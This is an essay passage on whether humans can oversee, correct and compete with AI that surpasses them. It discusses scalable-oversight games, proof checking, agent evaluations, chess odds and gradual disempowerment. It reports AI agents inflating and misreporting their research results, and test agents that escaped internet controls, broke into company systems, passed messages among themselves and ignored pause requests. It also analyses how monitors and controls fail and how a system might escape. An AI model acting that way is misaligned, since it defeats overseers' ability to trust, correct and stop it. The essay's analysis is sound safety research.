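In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how well oversight works as the capability gap grows. They had language models play games in which one model is the overseer and the other tries to defeat oversight. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role, so that the overseer's chance of winning follows the Elo formula. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

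"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that as a model's general ability grows, its rating in a role stays flat until it can play at all, rises in a straight line, then goes flat again once it plays perfectly. The pattern held in a counting game where two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, then adding 5 minus whatever the opponent just added, which gives 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who knows this and goes first will beat any superintelligence. When a task has a ceiling like this, a gap in general ability stops mattering once both players reach it.

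The four games meant to resemble real oversight showed no ceiling of this kind and differed a lot. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models defending opposite answers, then picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for hidden behaviour. In Wargames, the overseer tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping while another model narrates.

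| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Projected oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, and faster than the opponent's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so the higher Debate figure is not necessarily the best result of the four.

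Nothing special happens when the overseer and the AI have equal general ability. The overseer's chance of success follows the smooth, S-shaped Elo curve, which is steepest where the two sides have equal ratings in the game. That is also the point of equal general ability only if the overseer's head start is zero. The lines relating game rating to general ability bend where a model first becomes able to play and where it reaches perfect play, and those points depend on the task. All the players were models, so the scale has no human level on it.

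The flat lines weaken the four-step argument more than the smooth curve does. In Debate and Wargames, a stronger opponent did little or no better than a weak one, so success depended on the overseer's ability and hardly at all on the gap between overseer and opponent. That is consistent with the claim that judging takes competence, but it gives no reason for oversight to fail when the system becomes more capable than the overseer. Backdoor Code is evidence in the other direction, since only the opponent gained much from being smarter.

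I would not lean hard on any single number here.

The projections extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side levels off. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50 percent against the weakest overseers, so the 10 percent presumably describes models beyond those tested. Engels and colleagues also told the opponents to misbehave instead of training them to, and they point out that pretending to escape is very different from escaping.

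A wide gap might be easier to cross in stages. In what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each link. Suppose extra general ability raises both sides' ratings equally. If D is the total gap, n the number of equal links and A the overseer's head start in rating points, their formulas reduce to

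success = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's head start | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

With no head start, each extra link only adds a chance to fail, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is best. With a head start, a chain helps a little at this gap and far more at larger ones. For a gap of 2,000 points and a head start of 1,500, one link succeeds about 5 percent of the time and five links about 99 percent. But a head start of 1,500 means that the overseer loses only about one game in 5,600 to an equally capable opponent, and few real inspections are that reliable. The percentages for the four games already assume the best number of links, so adding more would not raise them. Engels and colleagues tested only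 single links, and in a real chain one bad judgement could spoil the links that follow.

### When adding a person makes the answer worse

Experiments with people come closer to the human level, though the largest collection of them is now dated. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, the combination was on average significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It beat the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and fell short of it where the AI outperformed people. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and giving people the final decision lowered accuracy.

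At parity, adding a person does go from improving results to worsening them. But this is parity with the people in the experiment, who were seldom the best in the world at the task, and the change is gradual. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a reviewer catches half of its ten mistakes. To avoid making the results worse, the reviewer can wrongly overrule at most five of the 90 correct answers, or one in 18. If the system improves to 99 correct answers, that limit falls to about one in 200. A reviewer who gets no worse at the job therefore does more and more damage as the system improves.

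Average accuracy is the wrong goal for some kinds of oversight. If one of ten mistakes would cause an explosion, catching it is worth spoiling a few good answers.

Later research on medical diagnosis found a larger role for people. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two make different mistakes. Weaker judges can improve on a stronger one in this way. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time, two others are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 92.8 percent of the time. The vote is no better than the strongest judge alone once the other two fall to 75 percent. By this calculation, people could remain useful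 judges well after AI surpasses them. But the calculation covers only honest mistakes, and a system trying to mislead people would have reason to put its errors where they don't look.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics in 2026 is the hardest test of the argument, because AI systems now prove results that no person had proved. One of these results concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists had relied on it for decades without a rigorous proof that it exists. OpenAI took its proof to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, the written version is 1,147 pages long, and the committee planned to release a version in the computer language Lean first. Reading the written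 version at ten pages a day would take 115 days.

An output is checkable if confirming that it is correct is much easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. Proofs written in Lean, a proof checker, are also checkable. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can test whether each step follows from the ones before. The program needs no insight, and it works the same way whether a person or a machine found the proof. People can therefore oversee checkable output even when no one is competent enough to produce it, because checking it takes far less skill.

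People still have to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted. Suppose someone offers a Lean proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file's definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Lean will accept a one-line proof, since any such even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the result will be worthless. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler problem. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee concludes that for such a problem a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Its earlier statement of 3 November describes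 the work as comparing the definitions and statements with the informal version and with those standard in physics and mathematics.

Checking a superhuman proof took world-class experts, but the expertise they needed was in what Yang–Mills theory is, and physicists had that long before the proof. They did not need to be able to find the proof themselves, and their job would not have become harder in proportion to the system's skill at finding proofs. This advantage depends on people having posed the question. If AI systems begin to pose their own questions and invent their own definitions, the statements they prove could become as hard to judge as the proofs are now.

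AI has produced correct proofs faster than mathematicians have come to understand them. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Tao. They accept that AI can solve major open problems and don't complain that its proofs are wrong. But they call solving such problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Normally, they write, mathematicians spend years giving talks about a solution and simplifying it until a student can learn it from a textbook. They fear that a fast enough supply of true-or-false verdicts will crowd out that process.

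In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that human mathematicians have already produced work that none of them can fully absorb alone, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages. He expects that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what AI produces, and doesn't regard that as a defect. His example shows that collective work took mathematics beyond the best individual's grasp long ago, without anyone concluding that mathematicians had lost the ability to judge it. But it is a weaker precedent than it looks, because at least one person understood each part of that proof well enough to write it.

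Conferences now have to judge papers whose human authors may not understand them. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that AI is more often producing, almost entirely by itself, work as good as that at major conferences in theoretical computer science. He adds that AI can also make reviewing faster and better. STOC, a leading conference in the field, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require a video of an author explaining each paper. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video tests the author's understanding, which a paper's correctness alone no longer shows.

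### Work that no procedure can check

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and had people grade the results against the standard it sets for employees. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65 percent of the graders' criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

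The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, a model set a limit too low, so that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was studying. The arithmetic would have been correct, so to catch the error a reader had to know how such experiments work and be suspicious of a 22 percent failure rate.

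*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer or updated models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. The people grading by hand could see a large difference that did not show up in the automatic scores because they were better at the work than either model.

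The four-step argument is strongest in this case. If the models overtake Epoch's staff at planning research, the staff will lose the advantage that made their grades informative, and the benchmarks won't replace it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the evaluator METR already finds capabilities harder to measure. Still, Epoch's results concern systems below expert level, so they show what good judging looks like before models pass the experts, but not how quickly it deteriorates afterward.

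Some work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a research plan, because its results can eventually be tested. People can compute a forecasting system's Brier score once the outcomes are known, without understanding how the system works. Engineers who can't follow a new bridge design can test the finished bridge by loading it with sandbags. For such work, the gap in ability between the system and its judges matters mainly before the results are in, but testing comes too late if the first failure is irreversible.

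### The overseer's time

Oversight can also fail when competent overseers run out of time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment in which two AI agents each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new method of training language models. Their results were compared with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, the better agent achieved 15 percent of that method's gains, and the other achieved nothing useful, so both performed far below the human experts.

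Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results, counting chance improvements between near-identical runs as progress. Their write-ups contained little that was directly untrue but left out that the methods barely helped, or that others had invented them first. The researchers therefore had to check every result. Because they did find the problems, the experiment is better evidence of how much work checking takes than of how often hurried reviewers make mistakes.

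The shortage of reviewers' time grows with the amount of work AI produces, whatever its quality. Suppose an agent does in one hour what would take a skilled person ten, and reviewing work takes a fifth as long as doing it by hand. Each hour of the agent's work then needs two hours of review, and a hundred agents running day and night would need two hundred reviewers on duty at all times. Reviewers can instead check a sample. If they check a random 5 percent of the items and spot every fault in those, they have a 92 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs in 50 separate items, but only a 5 percent chance of catching one that occurs once, even if it is disastrous.

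Small failure rates also add up over time. Engels and colleagues consider oversight repeated at regular intervals, where one failure means permanent loss of control. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after k rounds is (1 − p)^k. With a 1 percent failure rate and one round a month, that chance falls to one half in just under six years.

### After the best person falls behind

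For work that no procedure or event can check, the four-step argument is right that oversight eventually fails, but wrong about when. People lose the ability to judge a system when it reaches the ability of whoever is judging it, adjusted for the head start, and sooner if they are short of time. A company whose reviewers are ordinary engineers will reach that point long before its AI system designs better than the best engineer alive. Passing the best person still matters because, until then, anyone in doubt can in principle ask a person who knows better than the system. Afterward they have to rely on teams, other AI systems or the system's own account. This may make little difference to daily work, where hardly anyone consults the world's best expert, but a great deal of difference in a dispute over a dangerous design or a suspected deception.

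Teams can partly replace the best person where the work divides into pieces, as it did in the classification of finite simple groups. AI judges are another possible replacement, but they are not yet reliable for work that can't be checked. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Decoder reports that AI judges in a test of AI agents on real freelance projects hit the same limits as the agents they evaluate. One agent faked an image of a three-dimensional design, and the fake could be detected only by opening the design file and inspecting its shapes, which any competent human designer could have done.

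## Whether people can still stop or correct AI that exceeds them

Noticing that an AI system is doing harm helps only if somebody can then stop it, change it or undo what it did. According to one argument, correction is a contest between people and the system, which the more capable side wins, so people can no longer correct a system that exceeds every human.

People can often correct an AI system without its getting in the way. When a company withdraws a faulty model, it replaces some files on its own computers, and the model's capability makes no difference. Capability starts to matter when the system's own actions obstruct the correction, for example because it has copied itself to computers that the company doesn't control. Even a system with no hostility towards people has a reason to prevent shutdown if it pursues a goal competently, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the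 system is switched off.

### The human side is usually an organisation

Stopping a threat is usually the job of organisations such as police forces, armies, regulators and company security teams, rather than individuals. One of the proposed bans, a UK bill, also focuses on state authorities. An organisation can be much stronger than its cleverest member. Detectives don't need to be cleverer than a fraudster to catch him, because the police can follow many leads at once, freeze his accounts, ask another country for his records and wait years for him to make a mistake. The police could likewise still stop an AI system that exceeded every individual detective.

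An organisation can also be weaker than its average member, because an intruder chooses whom to approach. Suppose a company has 200 employees, any of whom could let an intruder in, and a trick fools each of them 2 percent of the time. If their chances are independent, trying the trick on all of them fools at least one 98 percent of the time. If the company instead requires two particular officers to approve entry, the trick works about once in 2,500 tries, or somewhat more often if the same story tends to fool both, even though each employee is as easy to fool as before.

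For people to lose the contest, then, it is neither necessary nor sufficient that the system exceed every human.

### A weaker system with many tries

By the Elo formula, a system rated 400 points below its opponents wins about one in 11 contests. If it can make 50 independent attempts, its chance of losing all of them is (10/11)^50, or under 1 percent. It will therefore almost always win at least once, although it is far weaker than the people it faces.

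Real attempts are rarely independent. The 9 percent might mean that one company in eleven has a gap in its defences that the system can find. In that case, 50 attempts on the same company are no more likely to succeed than one, and the system would have to try 50 different companies to have a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

Defenders also react to failed attempts. Suppose the system succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and after each failure people catch it and permanently end its attempts with probability q. If it can otherwise keep trying indefinitely, its chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + q − pq).

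| Chance that people catch the system after a failure | System 400 points weaker | System of equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 100% | 9% | 50% |

In this model, a system 400 points weaker than its defenders and caught after one failure in twenty does as well as a system equal to them and caught after every second failure. A 400-point difference in ability therefore has about the same effect as a tenfold difference in how often defenders notice a failure and respond.

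In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around those controls and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents that OpenAI meant to work separately left each other messages about what they had learned, so later agents could benefit from earlier failures. Early in the month, staff closed some of the agents' routes to the internet without yet understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back online within days. An alert on 19 July led to the agents' discovery, and OpenAI then stopped the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible.

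That model was roughly the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 scored under 8 percent that month on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people can finish, so the model probably didn't exceed people in general. The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test rather than trying to escape, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported another escape despite the security upgrades made after July.

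How alarming the 99 percent figure is depends on whether people can generally recover from failures, as OpenAI did from the July escape. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both find human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun describes a cat-and-mouse game in which countermeasures follow every breakthrough, while Yampolskiy says that there is no second chance. People can recover from losing one attempt in 50 if LeCun is right, but not if Yampolskiy is, in which case a system can be too dangerous long before it is an even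 match for them.

### Speed and copies

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described two forms of superintelligence that don't require any single thought beyond an expert's ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group.

Even at modest speeds, copies of an AI system could do far more work than the people guarding against it. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, does 240 person-hours of work a day, or six 40-hour weeks. A thousand such copies do about 115 person-years of work a day, while a security team of twenty people does four person-weeks. Copying also gives the system the advantages the police had over the fraudster, since it can follow a hundred leads at once and keep going when some fail.

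Adding copies doesn't increase ability proportionally, because some tasks can't be divided and copies can get in each other's way. According to OpenAI, the July agents divided up the labour, asked each other for help and pooled their work, which amplified their abilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. But some blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause, and agents didn't consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all.

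An AI's speed matters most when people are slow to respond. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real intruder that fast could start after the staff had gone home and finish before they came back.

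However, Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching during the test, that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can get through a fixed defence, but it provides little evidence about whether a security team watching the system could have removed it.

### Starting a rook down

Chess offers a way to measure how much a head start is worth against a superhuman opponent. An engine can play "at odds", meaning it starts the game without one of its pieces. The engine Leela Chess Zero is far stronger than any human, and its developers run versions that specialise in playing at odds.

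In November 2025, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero played masters and other strong players in Jerusalem. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, the slow pace of serious tournaments, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. According to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), the engine won 18, drew eight and lost five of the 31 games it started without a rook. The developers estimate that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even against it at these odds. If it started without a knight instead, they put the break-even rating at about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

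Without a handicap, a player rated 1,000 points below an engine can expect to score about one point in 317 games. The gap between a 2400-rated player and the best engines is more than 1,000 points. People and computers are rated on separate lists, so the comparison is rough, but a rook handicap seems to offset a gap of that size.

Time to think also helped the human players. In blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, the engine started without a rook and won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. Comparing these results with those from the slower games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that slow play improves a strong human's results at these odds by about 600 rating points. A delay that gives people time to think can therefore matter more than a large difference in talent between two people.

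People still had to use their advantage well. Every winner in Jerusalem scored at least 97 percent on a computer's measure of move quality, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The engine kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something. In 2026 the project offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player who could outscore the engine over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Most players would resign immediately with that handicap against someone of their own strength. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only one, Jeffery Xiong, succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14.

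People start with large advantages over AI, including control of buildings, electricity, the law and the police. These are like the extra pieces a weaker chess player might get against an engine. But the engine can only win back material on the board, while an AI system with internet access may be able to earn money and hire people, so people's advantage may not stay the same size.

### When the weaker player knows a trick

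The claim that the more capable side wins also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. This assumption can fail badly even far above the human level, as research on the board game Go has shown. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

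The attacking program played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones could be captured. KataGo lost 72 percent of its games even when it searched ten million positions a move. Human experts could learn the method, and the team's own Go expert used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Elo ratings can't represent these results, because the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beat professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

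KataGo's developer responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then adapted the attack and won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. They adapted it again for the May 2024 version, which had trained on the earlier attacks, and won 56 percent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Retraining had made the weakness harder to exploit by then but had not removed it.

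People can't count on finding such a weakness when they need to correct a superhuman system. Wang and colleagues could practise indefinitely against an unchanging copy of their opponent, whereas a system that detected it was losing might change its behaviour. They also needed a computer to discover the trick. Weaknesses of this kind can also work against people. If they rely on a superhuman AI to restrain other systems, a much weaker system may find a mistake that the superhuman one always makes.

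### What intelligence cannot hurry

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to work out how much a gap in intelligence matters when other things also limit what a system can do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, splits a system's competence, meaning its effect on the world, into three ingredients:

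- **Intelligence** (I) is how well the system picks out ideas that will turn out to work, given the same knowledge and computing power as its rivals.
- **Knowledge** (K) is what it can use without running experiments or breaking into anything.
- **Control** (C) is the set of actions open to it, which depends on its permissions, tools and physical access.

Each ingredient runs from 0 to 1, and Luuk combines them as

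competence = I × K × C + K × C + C.

The first term covers new discoveries that the system puts to use. The second covers following known recipes, which takes little intelligence. The third covers power alone, such as a mediocre dictator has after inheriting an army. Control is a factor in all three, so a system with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is.

If K is 0.5 and C is 0.1, raising intelligence from 0.1 to the maximum of 1 raises competence from 0.155 to 0.2, an increase of less than a third. Doubling control then doubles competence to 0.4. The formula guarantees this result because intelligence appears in only one of its three terms. Luuk doesn't offer it as a measured law, and it is more a clear statement of his view than evidence for it.

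His second step is a limit on how much faster intelligence can make discovery. An agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r are good. With probability β it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of choosing a good idea is

β + (1 − β)r.

A superintelligent agent with an intelligence level of β = 0.9 can be compared with an ordinary one with β = 0.1. If half the ideas are good, their chances of picking a good one are 95 and 55 percent, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is good, the chances are 90.1 and 10.9 percent, and it is 8.3 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer still, the speed-up approaches the ratio of the two intelligence levels, here 9, but never exceeds it.

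Luuk then simulated agents searching for useful discoveries among many useless ideas, where some discoveries become possible only after others. Each test takes one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one, because laboratory experiments can't run as fast as software. In some runs, ten important discoveries also require authorisation, which makes them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent takes to make every discovery open to it.

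| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no authorisation delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital setting, the delays add about 56 units to the ordinary agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's. Because the superintelligent agent took only 10.5 units without the delays, it now takes nearly five times as long, while the ordinary agent takes 1.6 times as long. Waiting for permission is one of the few things that greater intelligence doesn't shorten, provided the agent can't avoid the wait.

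The absolute times are less reassuring than the ratios. Even with delays, the superintelligent agent finishes in 51.5 units, well ahead of the ordinary agent without them. Replacing the superintelligent agent with the ordinary one slows progress by about 80 units in the digital setting, twice as much as the authorisation delays do. Luuk acknowledges that limiting intelligence might therefore be the better policy, but replies that if a system improves itself quickly, no operator could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there is also time for restrictions on control and knowledge to work. This reply concerns a system that is already running, whereas a prohibition would apply before anyone built it.

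The ceiling of 9 also depends on Luuk's choice of β = 0.1 for ordinary intelligence, a value not based on measurements of people. Compared with a weaker agent whose β is 0.009, the superintelligent agent is 54.5 times as fast in the digital setting without delays and 14.2 times as fast with them. Because β can't exceed 1, the model can't represent an agent that thinks of ideas missing from the pool, which is much of what people fear from superintelligence.

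Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems. It leaves out races between competitors, knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and instruments that could make later experiments faster. He defends the assumption that experiments don't get faster by arguing that a faster method would itself need testing before anyone could rely on it. To the objection that a superintelligence could learn by reasoning alone, he replies that discoveries about the physical world become knowledge only once experiments confirm them. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. He accepts that purely digital attacks can avoid the bottlenecks he describes, since an AI system might transfer money or reconfigure a company's servers before anyone reacts. He therefore wants the most dangerous digital actions to require a physical step, such as a person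 turning a key.

### Whether a large enough gap yields power

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) focuses on power rather than intelligence. It describes a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing and say that it is irrelevant whether it is humanlike or superhuman. They aim to break the first link by keeping even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

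They don't think a person should approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without reading it, or a less careful competitor would win the business. They prefer methods that other kinds of engineering already use. For example, engineers can limit a system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add automatic breakers that halt it when something passes a safety limit. They can also use a simple, reliable AI system to monitor a more capable one. None of these methods requires a person who is cleverer than the system, but somebody has to design them well, and OpenAI's two escapes within three months in 2026 show that a leading AI company can fail to do so.

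Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted that it would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting has been close so far. In persuasion, AI systems beat elite debaters even after an AI tool had coached the debaters, which counts against the idea that assistance closes the gap. But the people being persuaded in that experiment only had to change an opinion or give away part of a small bonus, which is very different from handing over access to a data centre.

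Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a large enough gap in intelligence yields power. A beginner who plays a chess engine can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be sure that he will lose. They argue that people likewise can't list the ways a far more intelligent system would get money, helpers and access, and shouldn't be reassured if they can't think of any. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control is enough without alignment (giving a system goals that agree with what people want).

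The strongest version of this reply is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, restricting control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection left. But he doesn't think superintelligence alone makes it true. The agent must find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before people respond. Whether it can do so depends on how people built the particular system.

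Odds chess gives some support to both sides. A rook was worth more than a thousand rating points, so a large gap in ability need not decide the contest. But almost every grandmaster who tried failed to beat an engine that had traded its queen for a knight, because the advantage was hard to convert into a win. Nobody loses to an engine from a position with checkmate in one move, because the move is easy to find and the engine has no reply. Turning off a single machine in a locked room may be as simple, but hunting down copies on thousands of computers around the world is more like a seventy-move endgame, which an AI could win with a smaller advantage in ability.

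Even if a large enough gap in ability would stop people from correcting an AI, it doesn't follow that correction fails as soon as a system surpasses the best human. Correction could fail well below that level or far above it, depending on what the system can access and how quickly people respond.

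## Whether people can still compete with AI that exceeds them

People could keep the ability to switch AI off and still lose most of their influence if nobody needed them any more. Most adults have an income because somebody wants their work. They can bargain because they can refuse to do it, and governments listen to them partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and cooperation. Aguirre warns that a system that does everything better than everyone would remove the need for people. According to the argument about competition, people would then lose their income, bargaining power and political weight.

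Even if AI were better than everyone, it is doubtful that this would mean nobody needs people. Employers seldom hire the best person in the world. They hire someone whose work is worth more to them than it costs, so a worker does not have to be better than the alternative to be worth hiring, and being better is not always enough.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But they think the larger reason is that these systems can't run without human labour and thought. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

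US consumers account for about 70 percent of the country's spending, and workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of its output for over a century, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, money stops flowing to workers, and companies lose their reason to make what workers would have bought. Managers who dislike this may have little choice, because a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than rivals that don't. Expectations speed the process up, because students who think AI will take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and the shortage of trained people then makes AI more necessary.

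Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or state payments but make a shrinking proportion of economic decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need human hosts. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful an ideology can become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now take on the same character after a few lines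 of prompting.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and can give less attention to their citizens. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and kept order with AI police would need its citizens even less.

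When people lose influence in one system, such as the economy, another can't easily make up for it. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but the government now supports its citizens instead of the other way round, which gives it leverage over them. They depend on the state rather than the market, just when the state has less reason to look after them.

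This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and mostly historical comparison. Retired people produce little, and no democracy has taken away their pensions for that reason, although they also vote in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. Both cases suggest that institutions can outlast the need that created them, at least while other people run them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, adds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

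Peak human ability plays almost no part in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They say that disempowerment does not require a sudden jump in capability. They note that AI-made stories, songs and pictures were already spreading widely because they were cheap and easy to tailor to each customer, even though AI could not always match the best people.

### Worse at everything and still employed

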